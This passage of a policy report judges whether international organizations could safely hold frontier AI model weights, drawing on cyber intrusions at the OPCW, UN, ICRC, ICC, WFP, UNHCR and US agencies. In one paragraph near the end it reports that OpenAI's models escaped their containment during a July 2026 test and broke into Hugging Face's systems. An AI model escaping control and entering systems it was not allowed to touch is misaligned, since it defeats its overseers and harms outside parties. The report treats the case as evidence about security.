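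The OPCW had noticed part of the wider campaign. In July 2018 its Director-General told member states that malicious software aimed at the organization had become much more frequent and sophisticated over the previous several months. In a statement on the day of the Dutch press conference, the OPCW (2018) dated the increase to early 2018 and said it had taken measures in response. These remarks concern attacks over the internet, and the OPCW has never claimed to have noticed the car. The OPCW also said that Dutch officials briefed the Director-General that day, almost six months after the attempt. It is unclear from the statement whether they had given an earlier warning in private.

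The British government reported that GRU hackers tried again in May 2018, the month after the MIVD sent the team home, by emailing OPCW staff while posing as Swiss federal authorities.

The failed attack in The Hague is also a poor basis for judging close-access attacks in general. The public knows about it because the Dutch caught the team, and the seized equipment then helped to document the successful operation in Lausanne. Other attacks may never have become public. The Electrospaces analysis argues that the officers' carelessness, such as keeping the taxi receipt and the list of old Wi-Fi connections, shows how little risk the GRU saw in this work.

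Four people spent a few days in The Hague on the operation, with support from colleagues in Moscow. That is far less effort than the year of work by 100 specialists that SL4 on RAND's scale is meant to withstand. A state that wanted a frontier model could send more careful people and keep trying after one team was caught.

### What the OPCW has spent since

Eight days after the Dutch press conference, the OPCW's Director-General asked member states for a special security fund. The OPCW's *Request for the Establishment of a Special Fund for Cybersecurity, Business Continuity* (2018) refers to new threats in general and to critical findings by internal auditors about the organization's plans for operating in an emergency. It does not mention the Russian team. The members agreed in November, and the OPCW's *Establishment of a Special Fund for Cybersecurity, Business Continuity* (2018) gave the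 fund €777,175 for an initial twelve months to cover computer security, emergency planning and building security.

The money came from an old budget surplus because members were worried about rising contributions. By October 2019, the OPCW had committed €499,965 of the €736,610 then in the fund (OPCW, *Financial Status of the Special Fund for Cybersecurity, Business Continuity*, 2019). A year later the balance was €440,027, all of which was committed or about to be (OPCW, *Financial Status of the Special Fund for Cyber Security, Business Continuity*, 2020).

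The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/1026* (2021) also supports an OPCW programme that includes privileged access management, software that controls the use of administrator accounts. This is a sensible response to the 2018 attempt because it limits what an intruder can do with a stolen password. The OPCW was therefore getting outside help with a basic safeguard three years after the attempt.

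Spending has since grown. In its budget decision for 2024–2025, the OPCW (2023) added €625,000 to a balance of €815,779. By mid-2025 the balance was €4,143,704, so at least €2.7 million more must have come from other sources. The OPCW (2025) then added €1,754,502 for 2026 and extended the fund for another two years. The addition is about 2% of the OPCW's €82.9 million budget for that year and again comes from a surplus, which at the OPCW consists mostly of contributions that members paid late. Other security spending comes from the regular budget, which pays for an Office of Confidentiality and Security. But the 2026 addition has to serve three purposes and is about a fifth of the $10 million that RAND's fourth class of attacker could spend on a single operation.

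These decisions list sums of money but no test results, so an outsider cannot tell whether another attack from a car outside the building would succeed today. They do show that the OPCW has had trouble with a much simpler threat. In December 2021 demonstrators forced their way into its main building, and in November 2025 the organization still needed money to finish the physical improvements that the break-in had shown were necessary. A custodian of AI weights would have to finish such work before accepting its first model.

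## The intrusions at the UN in 2019 and the Red Cross in 2021–22

The Russian team outside the OPCW never got onto its network, but two other groups of hackers got into the networks of the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In the summer of 2019, one group spent weeks in the networks of the UN offices in Vienna and Geneva. From November 2021, the other had access to ICRC servers that held personal data on more than 515,000 people. Each group used a flaw that the software's maker had already patched. Neither organization has named its attackers.

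Most of the evidence on the UN intrusion comes from the UN's auditors and an internal report leaked to the press. The account of the ICRC intrusion is fuller because the ICRC published most of the details, but it depends largely on what the ICRC has said.

### An unpatched server in Vienna

The hackers entered the UN through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents and running internal websites. Aamir (2020) identifies the flaw as CVE-2019-0604 in *Report reveals hackers infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year*. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019), Microsoft first published an advisory about it on 12 February 2019 and rated it critical.

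Microsoft released the fix in stages. On 12 March, it announced further updates that four versions of SharePoint needed for full protection (notice reproduced in BornCity, *Microsoft Security Notifications 03/12–14, 2019*, 2019). On 25 April, it added two more versions to the list and told users of SharePoint Server 2010 to install an additional update (notice reproduced in BornCity, 2019). An administrator who had installed the February update could therefore have wrongly thought a server was safe.

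The danger was public knowledge by 6 May, when the Australian agency issued an alert. Four days later, *Running SharePoint Server?* (woody, 2019) warned of widespread attacks and reminded readers that some versions needed two patches.

The attack on the UN began in mid-July, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If it began on 15 July, the UN had had 153 days to install the patch since Microsoft's first advisory, or 81 days since the April notice. Which count is fairer depends on the version of SharePoint the server ran, which is not public. In either case, reports that attacks were under way had been in the security news for nine weeks.

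The UN Office on Drugs and Crime managed the server. The UN's *Fourth annual progress report of the Board of Auditors* (2020) confirms that the server lacked a critical security update. Matt Suiche, a security researcher who reviewed the leaked report, thought the intruders had come in through the office's anti-corruption tracker, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS. If Suiche is right, a fairly minor application exposed two of the UN's main offices.

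### The spread to Geneva

Segmenting a network means dividing it into zones so that an intruder who controls one machine cannot easily reach the rest. The UN had segmented only the main networks at its New York headquarters and parts of its data centres, and the auditors found no further progress in 2019. The UN's central technology office told the auditors that weak segmentation and insufficient monitoring had let the intruders spread. They moved through the Vienna office's network to the UN office in Geneva, and from there to the UN human rights office across town.

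The leaked report, dated 20 September 2019, lists 42 servers as compromised and another 25 as suspicious. Three of the 42 belonged to the human rights office and two to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, according to *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered hack* (Inquirer, 2020), the fuller version of the Associated Press story. GIJN, an association of investigative journalists, counts dozens of servers in Geneva and four in Vienna. Most of the compromised servers were therefore in Geneva, although the unpatched server was in Vienna.

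The intruders also reached the Microsoft Active Directory systems of the Vienna office, the Geneva office and the human rights office. Active Directory lists an organization's users and sets what each of them may open. The accounts the intruders accessed included those of domain administrators, who by default control every other account in their part of the network. An intruder with such an account has little need to exploit further software flaws, because the account already permits almost any action.

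The intruders seem to have moved quickly. The human rights office dates the intrusion into its systems to July. If the attack began in the middle of that month, the intruders took only about two weeks to get from a server in Vienna to a separate office in Geneva.

### Detection, and what the intruders took

According to the auditors, the UN discovered the breach only when the intruders compromised a development server, used to write and test software, at the human rights office. Nobody had noticed them in Vienna or in the main Geneva office. The UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, dated the discovery to August. The Washington Examiner's *UN suffered ‘serious’ hack of dozens of servers last year* adds that technical staff received a warning on 30 August to assume that the intruders had compromised the entire domain.

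The best available estimate of the dwell time is 46 days, from 15 July to 30 August. This may be too long, because someone may have noticed the intruders some days before the warning. It may also be too short, because the intruders cleared the logs that would have recorded their activity, so July is only the earliest date for which investigators found traces.

On 17 September 2019, less than three weeks after the warning, the Secretary-General submitted a progress report on the UN's technology strategy. It stated that better threat management had significantly reduced the time between an incident and its detection. The leaked internal report, written three days later, contains the phrase "still counting our casualties". When the auditors asked for details of the improvement, the technology office replied that it had prevented some email attacks, which does not show how quickly it detected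 incidents. A supplier considering whether to deposit a model with an international body should ask for measured detection times.

Press reports say about 400 gigabytes of data were stolen, a figure that SC Magazine attributes to one unnamed UN official. The amount was probably hard to measure precisely, because the intruders had cleared the logs and hidden their route out, and technicians had not identified the outside servers that received the data. The stolen material included lists of users, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the compromised servers could also have given access to staff details and commercial contracts.

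If the estimate is roughly right, the intruders took about 400 gigabytes, a little over a quarter of the 1.4 terabytes that a compressed leading model occupies. At the same average rate, they would have needed 161 days to copy the whole model. An organization that did not notice the first part leaving might not have noticed the rest.

The UN's public statements about the damage are hard to reconcile. In written answers to the Associated Press, Dujarric called the attack serious and said it had compromised core infrastructure. At a press conference the same day, transcribed in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, he said it was "not a landmark event". When a journalist asked why the UN had not warned partner organizations whose data might have been on the computers, Dujarric answered that the server in question held only non-sensitive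 test data. That may have been true of the development server at the human rights office, but his answer did not address the other servers on the list.

The human rights office was the most sensitive of the three targets, because people who report abuses by their governments rely on it to protect them. Its spokesman, Rupert Colville, said, "Nothing confidential was compromised." The UN Human Rights Office's *Clarification of circumstances surrounding hacking of OHCHR* (2020) reports that the intruders reached development servers that held dummy data and were not connected to the office's regular systems. They also got into the directory of user names for staff and devices, but did not obtain passwords or reach anything else.

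This account is plausible, and the leaked report does not directly contradict it. But it covers only one of the offices, and the cleared logs make it difficult to prove what an intruder did not open. The directory was also more useful to the intruders than the word "dummy" might suggest, because it listed the office's staff accounts. A government that wants to know who is collecting testimony against it could start with that list and use it to address fraudulent emails.

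### Five months of silence

The UN told very few of its staff about the intrusion. On 26 September, staff received an email about infrastructure maintenance. Adams writes in *Leaked Report Reveals United Nations Suffered Major Data Breach* that the organization told them to reset their passwords but not why. Ian Richards, president of the UN Staff Council, learned no more than other staff.

The intrusion became public on 29 January 2020, 152 days after the warning to technical staff, when The New Humanitarian, a news organization that was once part of the UN, published the contents of the leaked report. Dujarric said the offices in Geneva and Vienna had decided against public disclosure because they could not determine the exact nature and scope of the incident. At the press conference, he said that those who needed to be notified had been. The UN is exempt from breach-notification laws,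 so no national authority could have forced it to say more.

Technicians in Geneva worked through at least two weekends to disconnect the local data centre from the internet, change passwords and check that the systems were clean. They had to rebuild 20 machines. As of the September report, they did not know what kind of malware the intruders had used or how the intruders had kept their access, so it would have been hard to be sure the intruders were gone.

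The auditors worked between late January and early March 2020 and reported that repairs were continuing. Network segmentation was one of ten urgent measures in a five-year UN strategy that ended in February 2020, before all ten were complete. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Fourth annual progress report of the Board of Auditors* (2020) attributes critical incidents to such failures. The committee, which advises the General Assembly on spending, was seriously concerned about the UN's ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. Money and the central technology office's limited authority contributed to the delay.

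### The ICRC's servers and the Swiss host

The Red Cross and Red Crescent run the Restoring Family Links service, which traces people separated from their families by war, disaster or migration. The data came from at least 60 national societies and included names, locations and contact details. Some of it concerned detainees and missing people, whom a hostile government or armed group might want to find.

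Early reports disagreed about whose computers the hackers had entered. The first version of the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022), published on 19 January, said the target was an external company in Switzerland that stored data for the ICRC. A correction on the page now says the attackers targeted the ICRC's own servers, not the company that hosted them. On 28 January, the French Red Cross' *Cyber security incident and data breach affecting data hosted by ICRC servers* (2022) still told the people affected that the breach was at a data centre provider. The British Red Cross' *Statement on International Committee of the Red Cross cyber attack* (2022), from late February, correctly describes an intrusion into the ICRC's network and servers.

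The distinction matters for deciding who was at fault. The Swiss company provided the premises, but the ICRC was responsible for the software on the servers and had left it unpatched. A custodian that rented space in a commercial data centre would also be responsible for its own software, and could lose the weights through it even if the building had excellent guards and locks.

### Seventy days inside the ICRC

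According to the ICRC (2022), the attackers entered its systems on 9 November 2021 through CVE-2021-40539, a flaw in ManageEngine ADSelfService Plus. The product, made by the software company Zoho, lets staff reset their own passwords and use one login for several systems. A flaw in it is especially dangerous because other systems rely on it to verify who a user is.

Zoho released the fix on 6 September 2021, 64 days before the ICRC intrusion. On 16 September, 54 days before the intrusion, the FBI, the US Coast Guard's cyber command and the US cyber security agency CISA published a joint warning, *APT Actors Exploiting Newly Identified Vulnerability in ManageEngine ADSelfService Plus*. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed hackers. The agencies knew of attacks as early as August. They strongly urged users to install the update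 and also urged them to keep the product off the open internet.

The ICRC attributes the delay to the number of patches it installs, as any large organization could. It installs tens of thousands a year, or at least 80 or so every working day, and did not get to this one in time. But this patch was more urgent than most because it closed a critical flaw in a login system, and the US government had announced that attackers were exploiting the flaw. The ICRC accepts that its process for managing such flaws failed and says it immediately changed the process and the tools.

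Once inside, the intruders used tools that let them pass as ordinary users or administrators. They do not seem to have spread as widely as the UN's intruders did. The ICRC had segmented its systems and reports that no other servers were affected. It has not published technical evidence for this, but as soon as it confirmed the breach, it took the compromised servers offline and was able to keep the others running.

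The ICRC's anti-malware software blocked some of the intruders' files but missed most, which the attackers had built to get past it. Under an improvement programme that began in February 2021, the ICRC was also installing endpoint detection and response software, which watches how programs behave on each machine instead of only comparing files with known threats. A security company hired by the ICRC then noticed an anomaly. On 18 January 2022, 70 days after the hackers entered, investigators established that they had been in the system.

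The ICRC detected the intrusion when it did partly by luck. If it had planned the installation for the summer of 2022, the intruders might have stayed for months longer. The ICRC cites an IBM finding that organizations took an average of 212 days to identify a breach in 2021. Its own 70 days was quick by comparison, but that would still be plenty of time to steal a leading model's weights.

The ICRC presumes that the intruders copied the data, because they had the means to. As of June 2022, it knew of no sign that anyone had published or traded the data. It also found that nobody had deleted any records, though copying was the greater danger to the people in the database. The French Red Cross told people that it "did not lose any data", which is true only in the sense that none was deleted.

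### Why encryption did not help

The ICRC had encrypted the data, but the intruders could still read it. The ICRC has not described its encryption in detail. Generally, encrypted data is unreadable without the key, but a server that people use every day needs access to that key to show them records. When a caseworker logs in and opens a file on a missing person, the server checks the caseworker's identity, decrypts the record and displays it. An intruder logged in as that caseworker sees the same readable record, and one logged in as an administrator may be able to see every record.

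Encryption of this kind is still useful because it protects the data if someone steals a drive or an employee of the hosting company copies one. It does not protect against someone the system has accepted as a user, and the ICRC's attackers had come in through the product that handled logins.

An organization can reduce the danger by keeping the encryption keys off the server, for example on its users' own devices. The server then holds only encrypted data, so it cannot easily search the records. That would be hard for a tracing service to accept, because it works by matching names that families give in one country with names recorded in another.

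The same difficulty applies to a custodian that runs a model for users, because AI chips can compute only with decrypted weights. An intruder with an administrator's account on the machines running the model would be close to getting a readable copy, even if the custodian had encrypted its drives well. Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, which is typical of SL3 on RAND's scale, would help against a single stolen account, but less against an intruder who controlled the account directory, as the UN's intruder did, and could approve the request from a second account.

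A sealed copy avoids most of this. Nobody needs to read it day to day, so the custodian can keep the key on a separate device that never connects to a network. A hacker who stole the encrypted file could not use it. That protection would end if someone stored a copy of the key on the office network.

### The two cases compared

| | UN, 2019 | ICRC, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| From patch to entry | About 153 days from the first advisory, 81 from the last revision | 64 days |
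| Dwell time | About 46 days, but the intruders cleared the logs | 70 days |
| Spread | Two cities, three account directories, 42 servers | The servers for one service |
| How it came to light | Intruders reached a development server in a third office | A hired security company found an anomaly, with new monitoring software |
| Public disclosure | By the press, 152 days after the internal warning | By the ICRC, one day after confirming the breach |
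| Repair | Still under way about six months after the warning | Back online by June 2022, after outside testing |

The UN's shorter dwell time does not mean that it was better at finding intruders, because by the time it noticed them they had administrator accounts in a network that stretched across two countries. The ICRC took longer to notice its intruders, but it confined the damage to one service and could say when they had arrived. For a custodian of AI weights, the ICRC's result would be better, except that confining an intruder to one service achieves nothing if that service holds the weights.

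The shutdown also disrupted efforts to reunite missing people with their families. The Red Cross and Red Crescent normally reunite an average of 12 people a day, and the ICRC had to switch off the system that supports this work while it looked for other ways to continue. The system was still offline on 25 February, 38 days after the ICRC confirmed the breach. A custodian that ran a model for hospitals and ministries would face the same choice between keeping a possibly compromised service running and cutting off the people who depend on it.

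Before relaunching, the ICRC added a new two-factor login and had outsiders test the system by trying to break in. In 2022 it also opened what it calls a delegation for cyberspace, which Rodenhäuser, Pelucchi and De France describe as a secure place to develop and test digital services for the people it helps. The UN adopted a new security plan in December 2019, but the auditors found that the plan had no way to hold departments accountable for carrying it out.

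### Ordinary failures and hard ones

Both intrusions began with an ordinary failure to install available patches, even though government agencies had publicly drawn attention to the flaws. Exploiting a server that had missed a critical update for two months or more did not require a state's resources. The UN's weak network segmentation was also an ordinary failure, but harder to excuse because the UN had listed the problem in its own strategy years earlier. Its patchy monitoring was another ordinary failure, as its central intrusion detection system covered only selected locations.

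Parts of the ICRC attack would have challenged a better-prepared organization. The attackers disguised their programs and hid most of them from the anti-malware software. The ICRC says the attackers' tools were not publicly available and are used mainly by skilled state-type groups. In February 2022 it called the attack "state-like" (Worley, 2022, *ICRC says cyberattack was 'state-like' in nature*).

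The ICRC also stresses that the attackers wrote code to run only on its servers, identified by their MAC addresses, the unique numbers assigned to network hardware. This is good evidence that they chose the ICRC deliberately, but weaker evidence of their skill, since anyone already on a network can look up these addresses. A hacked organization also has some reason to emphasize how capable its attackers were. Even so, the files built to evade detection suggest a group well above RAND's second class of attacker, the lone professional with a budget of up to $10,000.

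The UN's attackers are harder to judge. Dujarric said their methods indicated a high level of resources and determination, and another UN official, speaking anonymously, thought a state might be behind the attack. Jake Williams, a former US government hacker who read the leaked report, agreed that it looked like espionage, because the intruders had infected relatively few machines and targeted the account directories. But he did not think they were among the best, because they had cleared the logs, whereas the most skilled hackers edit them to remove their own traces. The UN had not identified the malicious software when the report was written, so there is little other evidence to judge the attackers by. A competent criminal group could probably have done everything described in the public record.

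Prompt patching would have closed the routes used in both breaches, but it might not have kept the attackers out. A group that had singled out the ICRC and was prepared to write code for its servers might well have tried another way in, perhaps a fraudulent email or a flaw that nobody else knew about. That would have taken more time, though, and each further attempt would have given the ICRC a chance to notice the attackers.

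For several weeks, patching could not have helped anyone, because attackers were already exploiting the Zoho flaw in August 2021 and the fix did not exist until 6 September. An organization attacked in those weeks had to rely on keeping the product off the internet, limiting how far an intruder could go and noticing the intrusion quickly. A body that held frontier weights should expect to be attacked in such a period, because states that know of secret flaws would have a strong reason to use them against it. Intruders first got into both the UN and the ICRC through flaws that already had fixes, which are easier to defend against.

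### Secrecy and openness after a breach

An organization can have good reasons to stay quiet for a while after it discovers an intrusion. Hackers who learn they have been noticed may destroy evidence or hide more deeply, and publishing details of a vulnerability before fixing it could help others exploit it. The human rights office also worried that news of the hack would frighten people out of reporting abuses.

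These reasons justify days or weeks of silence, but the UN kept quiet for five months. Its stated reason, that it could not determine the scope, is weak, because an organization that does not know whose data the intruders took needs to warn more people. Peter Micek, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, called the decision not to tell staff terrible for security. Staff who have heard only about maintenance have no reason to look out for fraudulent messages that use the stolen data.

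The ICRC announced the breach the day after confirming it, and two days after that published a separate page on what it knew (ICRC, 2022). It later named the flaw and admitted that it had failed to install the patch. Together with the national societies, it began contacting the people affected by phone and letter, and by sending teams to some remote places. It did not disclose the technical design of its systems. Publishing quickly led to one significant error, the confusion about the Swiss company, which the ICRC corrected. The ICRC also has legal immunities in many countries, so the difference between the ICRC and the UN was probably due more to choice than to law.

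A custodian of AI weights would find it harder than the ICRC did to decide when to disclose a breach. If it admitted a theft, suppliers might never deposit weights with it again, so its managers would have a strong motive to wait until they were certain. If the intruders had cleared the logs, that certainty might never come. The supplier needs to hear about a suspected intrusion within hours, because it may use the same software as the custodian and the thieves may be trying to exploit the same flaw in its systems. Member governments need to know soon afterwards, while they might still intercept the thieves or keep them from getting the chips they would need. The public announcement can wait until the custodian has fixed the flaw. Setting these deadlines in the founding agreement would be safer than leaving them to whoever is in charge at the time.

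## Later breaches and what the record can show

Since September 2023, five more international bodies have reported six security incidents. The International Criminal Court (ICC) had two, and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the World Food Programme (WFP) and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had one each. A supplier of AI models could reasonably decide from this list that no such body should hold its weights, although hackers breached much richer national agencies in the same period. The published cases also probably leave out many thefts of the kind a custodian should fear most.

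### Six incidents since 2023

The ICC, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, resembles a custodian of weights more closely than the other four do, because governments have strong reasons to spy on it. Its monitoring system raised an alert in mid-September 2023. Five weeks later, the ICC (2023) said the evidence so far pointed to a targeted and sophisticated attack aimed at espionage. The Netherlands, which hosts the court, and outside specialists had helped it respond. The court could not yet confirm who was responsible, and it promised to contact people directly if it found that the intruders had reached their data. It also said that a hostile intelligence officer had almost got into the court as an intern. A state that wanted model weights could likewise try to hack the custodian's network and place an agent on its staff at the same time.

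In late June 2025 the court detected another incident, which the ICC (2025) also called sophisticated and targeted. It said its alert system quickly caught the attack. That is encouraging, because the UN was slow to notice its intruders in 2019. But the court has not said when the attackers in either of its own incidents got in, so outsiders cannot work out how long they went undetected. According to JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025), the court also had not disclosed whether the 2025 attackers reached sensitive legal data.

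The UNDP and ICAO cases involved ordinary office systems. SecurityWeek reports that the UNDP learned on 27 March 2024 that extortionists had stolen personnel and procurement data. They had attacked local systems in UN City, a complex in Copenhagen that houses nearly a dozen UN agencies. The 2025 breach at ICAO, which sets standards for civil aviation, affected recruitment systems.

The WFP breach was much more serious for the people involved. Palestinians in Gaza use a WFP application to register for food and cash, and TechNadu's *WFP Gaza Data Breach Exposes 600,000 UN Food Agency Household Records* dates the intrusion to 14 May 2026. The WFP told aid recipients on Telegram 17 days later, on 31 May. The intruders accessed names, identity and phone numbers, and locations for about 600,000 households. Goldberg and Loy, in *Data of 600000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack*, call it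 possibly the largest known breach of aid recipients' data. More than 2 million people had registered, according to ICTJ's *Data of 600,000 Gaza Households Exposed in WFP Cyber-Attack* (2026), or between three and four for each exposed household, so the breach may have covered nearly everyone in the system. The WFP suspended the application and has not identified the attackers.

On 4 December 2026, UNHCR disclosed that someone had broken into the system it uses to monitor refugees' health and nutrition. Greig (2026), in *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach*, reports that the attackers got in through a vulnerability that UNHCR did not specify. They exposed personal details of 660,000 people in at least 11 countries, all African except Bangladesh. For 140,000 people, the data included health information. UNHCR did not say when the attack took place and does not know who was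 behind it.

| Body and date | System | Way in | What the attackers reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, April 2018 | Headquarters Wi-Fi | Antenna in a parked car | Nothing | Dutch intelligence was watching the team |
| UN in Vienna and Geneva, 2019 | 42 servers, three account directories | Unpatched SharePoint server | User lists; about 400 gigabytes by one estimate | Intruders reached a development server |
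| ICRC, 2021–22 | Family tracing service | Unpatched login software | Data on more than 515,000 people | A hired security company found an anomaly |
| ICC, September 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; the aim was espionage | The court's monitoring |
| UNDP, March 2024 | Local systems in Copenhagen | Not stated | Personnel and procurement data | Not stated |
| ICAO, 2025 | Recruitment | Not stated | Recruitment data | Not stated |
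| ICC, June 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The court's alert system |
| WFP, May 2026 | Gaza aid registration | Not stated | Data on about 600,000 households | The WFP detected unauthorized access |
| UNHCR, disclosed December 2026 | Refugee health information | Unspecified vulnerability | Data on 660,000 people, 140,000 with health data | Not stated |

The number of people affected is a fair measure of the harm, but not of how hard the attack was. A skilled operation against the ICC might copy only one witness list, even though a breach of a weak registration website can expose half a million families. A custodian would learn more from how the attackers got in, how long they stayed and what stopped them. The ICRC published most of this about its own breach, but the bodies attacked since then have revealed much less, so outsiders cannot tell whether international organizations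 have become quicker at installing patches since 2019.

### National agencies and AI companies

American federal agencies have far more money than any of these bodies, but hackers successfully attacked several of them in 2026 too. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) lists the main cases. In August, a ransomware attack hit a computer system at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives that held information about the targets of its investigations. In September, a criminal group called ShinyHunters breached the FBI's recruitment site and allegedly took data on every FBI employee. In October, hackers took down a platform that all the federal bankruptcy courts use. Greig also links to an ABC News report that a breach at the Pentagon exposed sensitive data on 3 million people, more than four times as many as in the UNHCR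 case.

Three more cases became public in November. One was a suspected attack on the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police across the United States use to check warrants and criminal records. Stevenson (2026), in *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach*, reported on 21 November that the FBI had not publicly confirmed the breach and that it was unclear whether anyone had copied or changed records. A former FBI official told CNN that attackers might threaten the accuracy of the records as well as their secrecy.

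Within days, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* that the bureau gave affected financial institutions more time to file their reports but did not disclose what the attackers might have seen. The third case was a breach of a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public and commercial information.

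The evidence for some of these cases is thin. Public information about the FBI database and the CIA system comes largely from anonymous sources. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, also counts an intrusion at the National Security Agency (NSA), but the agency's known problem that month was a network outage. Cooper (2026), in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the month's outages largely to hurried patching, so the NSA case is better left out.

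A custodian can learn the most from the CIA breach. An unnamed source told Starks that it did not touch classified networks or information. If so, the agency lost control of one system without endangering its most important secrets, which it keeps elsewhere. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that systems for analysing public information are hard to protect because they have to stay open to the internet. He added that the breach could still do harm, because an adversary who sees what analysts search for learns what interests them and what they have missed. A custodian's office network would be similarly exposed even if the system storing the weights was safe.

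AI companies have had breaches as well. The best-documented recent case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself disclosed the incident and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it unprecedented. The models escaped OpenAI's containment and got into Hugging Face's systems, so both companies' defences failed in the same incident.

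The July incident was not a theft of frontier weights. The one or two leaks of leading models that RAND counts involved companies' models. These leaks do not show that companies are worse guardians than international organizations, because international organizations had no weights to lose.

### What the published cases leave out

A breach becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody then reveals it. Both steps favour some kinds of attack over others.

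Extortionists reveal their breaches because they want money, while spies try to stay hidden. In *Cybersecurity in the United Nations system organizations*, a survey of the system's defences for the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how the UN system works, Flores Callejas, Afifi and Lozinskiy (2021) argue that skilled attackers usually have no reason to reveal either their presence or the flaw they used, so the true number of breaches is probably much higher than the reported one. A state that stole a model would want to run it secretly and might want to return for the next one. The published record is therefore weakest on covert theft by states, which is the concern here.

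Whether a breach becomes public also depends on the type of data. When the WFP loses the locations of families in a war zone, it has to warn hundreds of thousands of people, and the warning soon reaches the press. A custodian that lost model weights might need to tell only the supplier and a few governments, all of which could prefer silence. The public list of breaches would then consist mostly of aid and personnel systems, even if attackers succeeded just as often against secret ones.

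Better detection can also make an organization look worse. Suppose intruders get into two organizations ten times each. The first notices eight of the intrusions and publishes six, while the second notices two and publishes one. Counting published intrusions makes the first look six times as bad, although intruders got into both equally often and the first is the safer place to keep something valuable. The ICC may look worse for this reason, since its own monitoring caught both of its known incidents.

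Nobody has the figures needed to tell whether international bodies are breached more often than national agencies. A fair comparison would require knowing how many systems each runs, how many serious attempts each faces and what share of successful ones each detects. The UN system alone includes dozens of organizations with offices all over the world, and the US government is far larger. The nine cases in the table and the American cases of 2026 are only examples, so comparing their counts would not show which group is breached more often.

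The UN inspectors had direct answers from the organizations as well as press reports. Every organization in the UN system had experienced some form of attack, but the reported damage was limited. Flores Callejas and colleagues were not reassured, because the organizations were assessing themselves and understandably did not want to expose their weaknesses. The inspectors think "unknown unknowns", the gaps an organization does not suspect, may be a greater worry than the gaps it knows about. They conclude that it would be misguided to judge the threat by the damage known so far.

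That warning applies more strongly in 2026. Clayton said that AI tools now let hackers attack on an unprecedented scale. If so, even a complete record of breaches up to 2025 would understate the future threat to any custodian, whether an international body, a government or a company.

### Does "often breached" mean "unfit"?

A breach somewhere in an organization is weak evidence about its ability to guard one particular thing, because almost every large organization has been breached. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one organization in five is fit to guard frontier weights, and that 90% of the fit ones and 95% of the unfit ones have had a publicly known breach. Then 18% of all organizations are fit and have had a public breach, while 76% are unfit and have had one. Learning of a breach lowers the probability that an organization is fit from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.76), or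 about 19%.

The failure behind a breach can be much stronger evidence. Suppose that 10% of fit organizations and 60% of unfit ones would leave a critical flaw unpatched for two months while attackers were publicly known to be exploiting it. Learning of such a lapse lowers the probability that an organization is fit from 20% to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.48), or 4%. The UN in 2019 and the ICRC in 2021 both had similar lapses. An organization with such a lapse would have to show what had changed since then if it now wanted to hold weights.

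Defenders of international custody can reply that these were office and aid systems, which have to be open to staff, partners and people with phones in refugee camps. A vault with no network connection would not be exposed in this way. This is a fair point, and the CIA case suggests that separation can work, at least for an agency with long practice in it. But the people who failed to patch a server would also decide who has access to the vault, unless the custodian had its own staff and chain of command.

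Anyone who wants to entrust weights to an international body needs positive evidence that it can protect them, because a supplier with a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars has every reason to refuse if the evidence is inconclusive. The favourable evidence is limited. The OPCW's staff did not fall for the fraudulent emails that preceded the Russian team's visit, the ICC detected both of its incidents itself, and the ICRC kept its intruders within one service. But the Dutch caught the team outside the OPCW and helped the ICC to recover, and nothing public shows an international organization holding off a leading state's intelligence service for long without a government's help.

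The record supports the judgement that several international organizations have run important systems below the standard that SL3 on RAND's scale would require, and that their existing office networks are not secure enough to hold frontier weights. The evidence from 2026 suggests the same is true of many American agencies' ordinary networks. The record does not establish that international bodies are worse at security than governments or companies of similar size, and it contains no test of an international body running an isolated vault for a model. The US government has decades of experience running separate networks for its secrets, though the public cannot check how often spies have got into them. More press coverage would not show how well a new custodian would perform, because that depends on who runs it, what they can spend and whether they can make the rest of the organization obey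 their security rules.

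## Money, staff and authority over security

The Joint Inspection Unit's 2021 review covers money, staff and authority over security for most of the UN system. Flores Callejas and colleagues sent two questionnaires to the organizations the unit oversees, held 45 interviews, and read internal policies, audit reports and the records of inter-agency committees. Their totals cover 27 organizations and leave out the International Trade Centre, which did not take part.

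The organizations largely assessed themselves, and the inspectors did not test whether any defence worked. Many organizations did not record security incidents systematically, and those that did used different methods. Because of the pandemic, the inspectors interviewed everyone by video, which may have made some officials less willing to share sensitive information. The review is fairly reliable on simple facts, such as whether an organization employs a security specialist, but much less reliable on how well the organization is protected.

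### Who does the work

At least 16 organizations had specialist security staff, though in some cases this meant one person working part-time. Ten others left security mainly to IT officers who also had other duties. Four had at most the beginnings of a security function. Many organizations relied on consultants and contractors, partly because experienced specialists are scarce everywhere.

Someone who runs both an organization's email and its security has to choose between them whenever an update requires switching the email off. A separate security officer doesn't fully solve this problem, because in most of the organizations that officer reported to the head of IT, whose priorities are cost and speed. Flores Callejas and colleagues wanted security officers to be able to speak to top management independently, though they did not recommend one reporting line for every organization.

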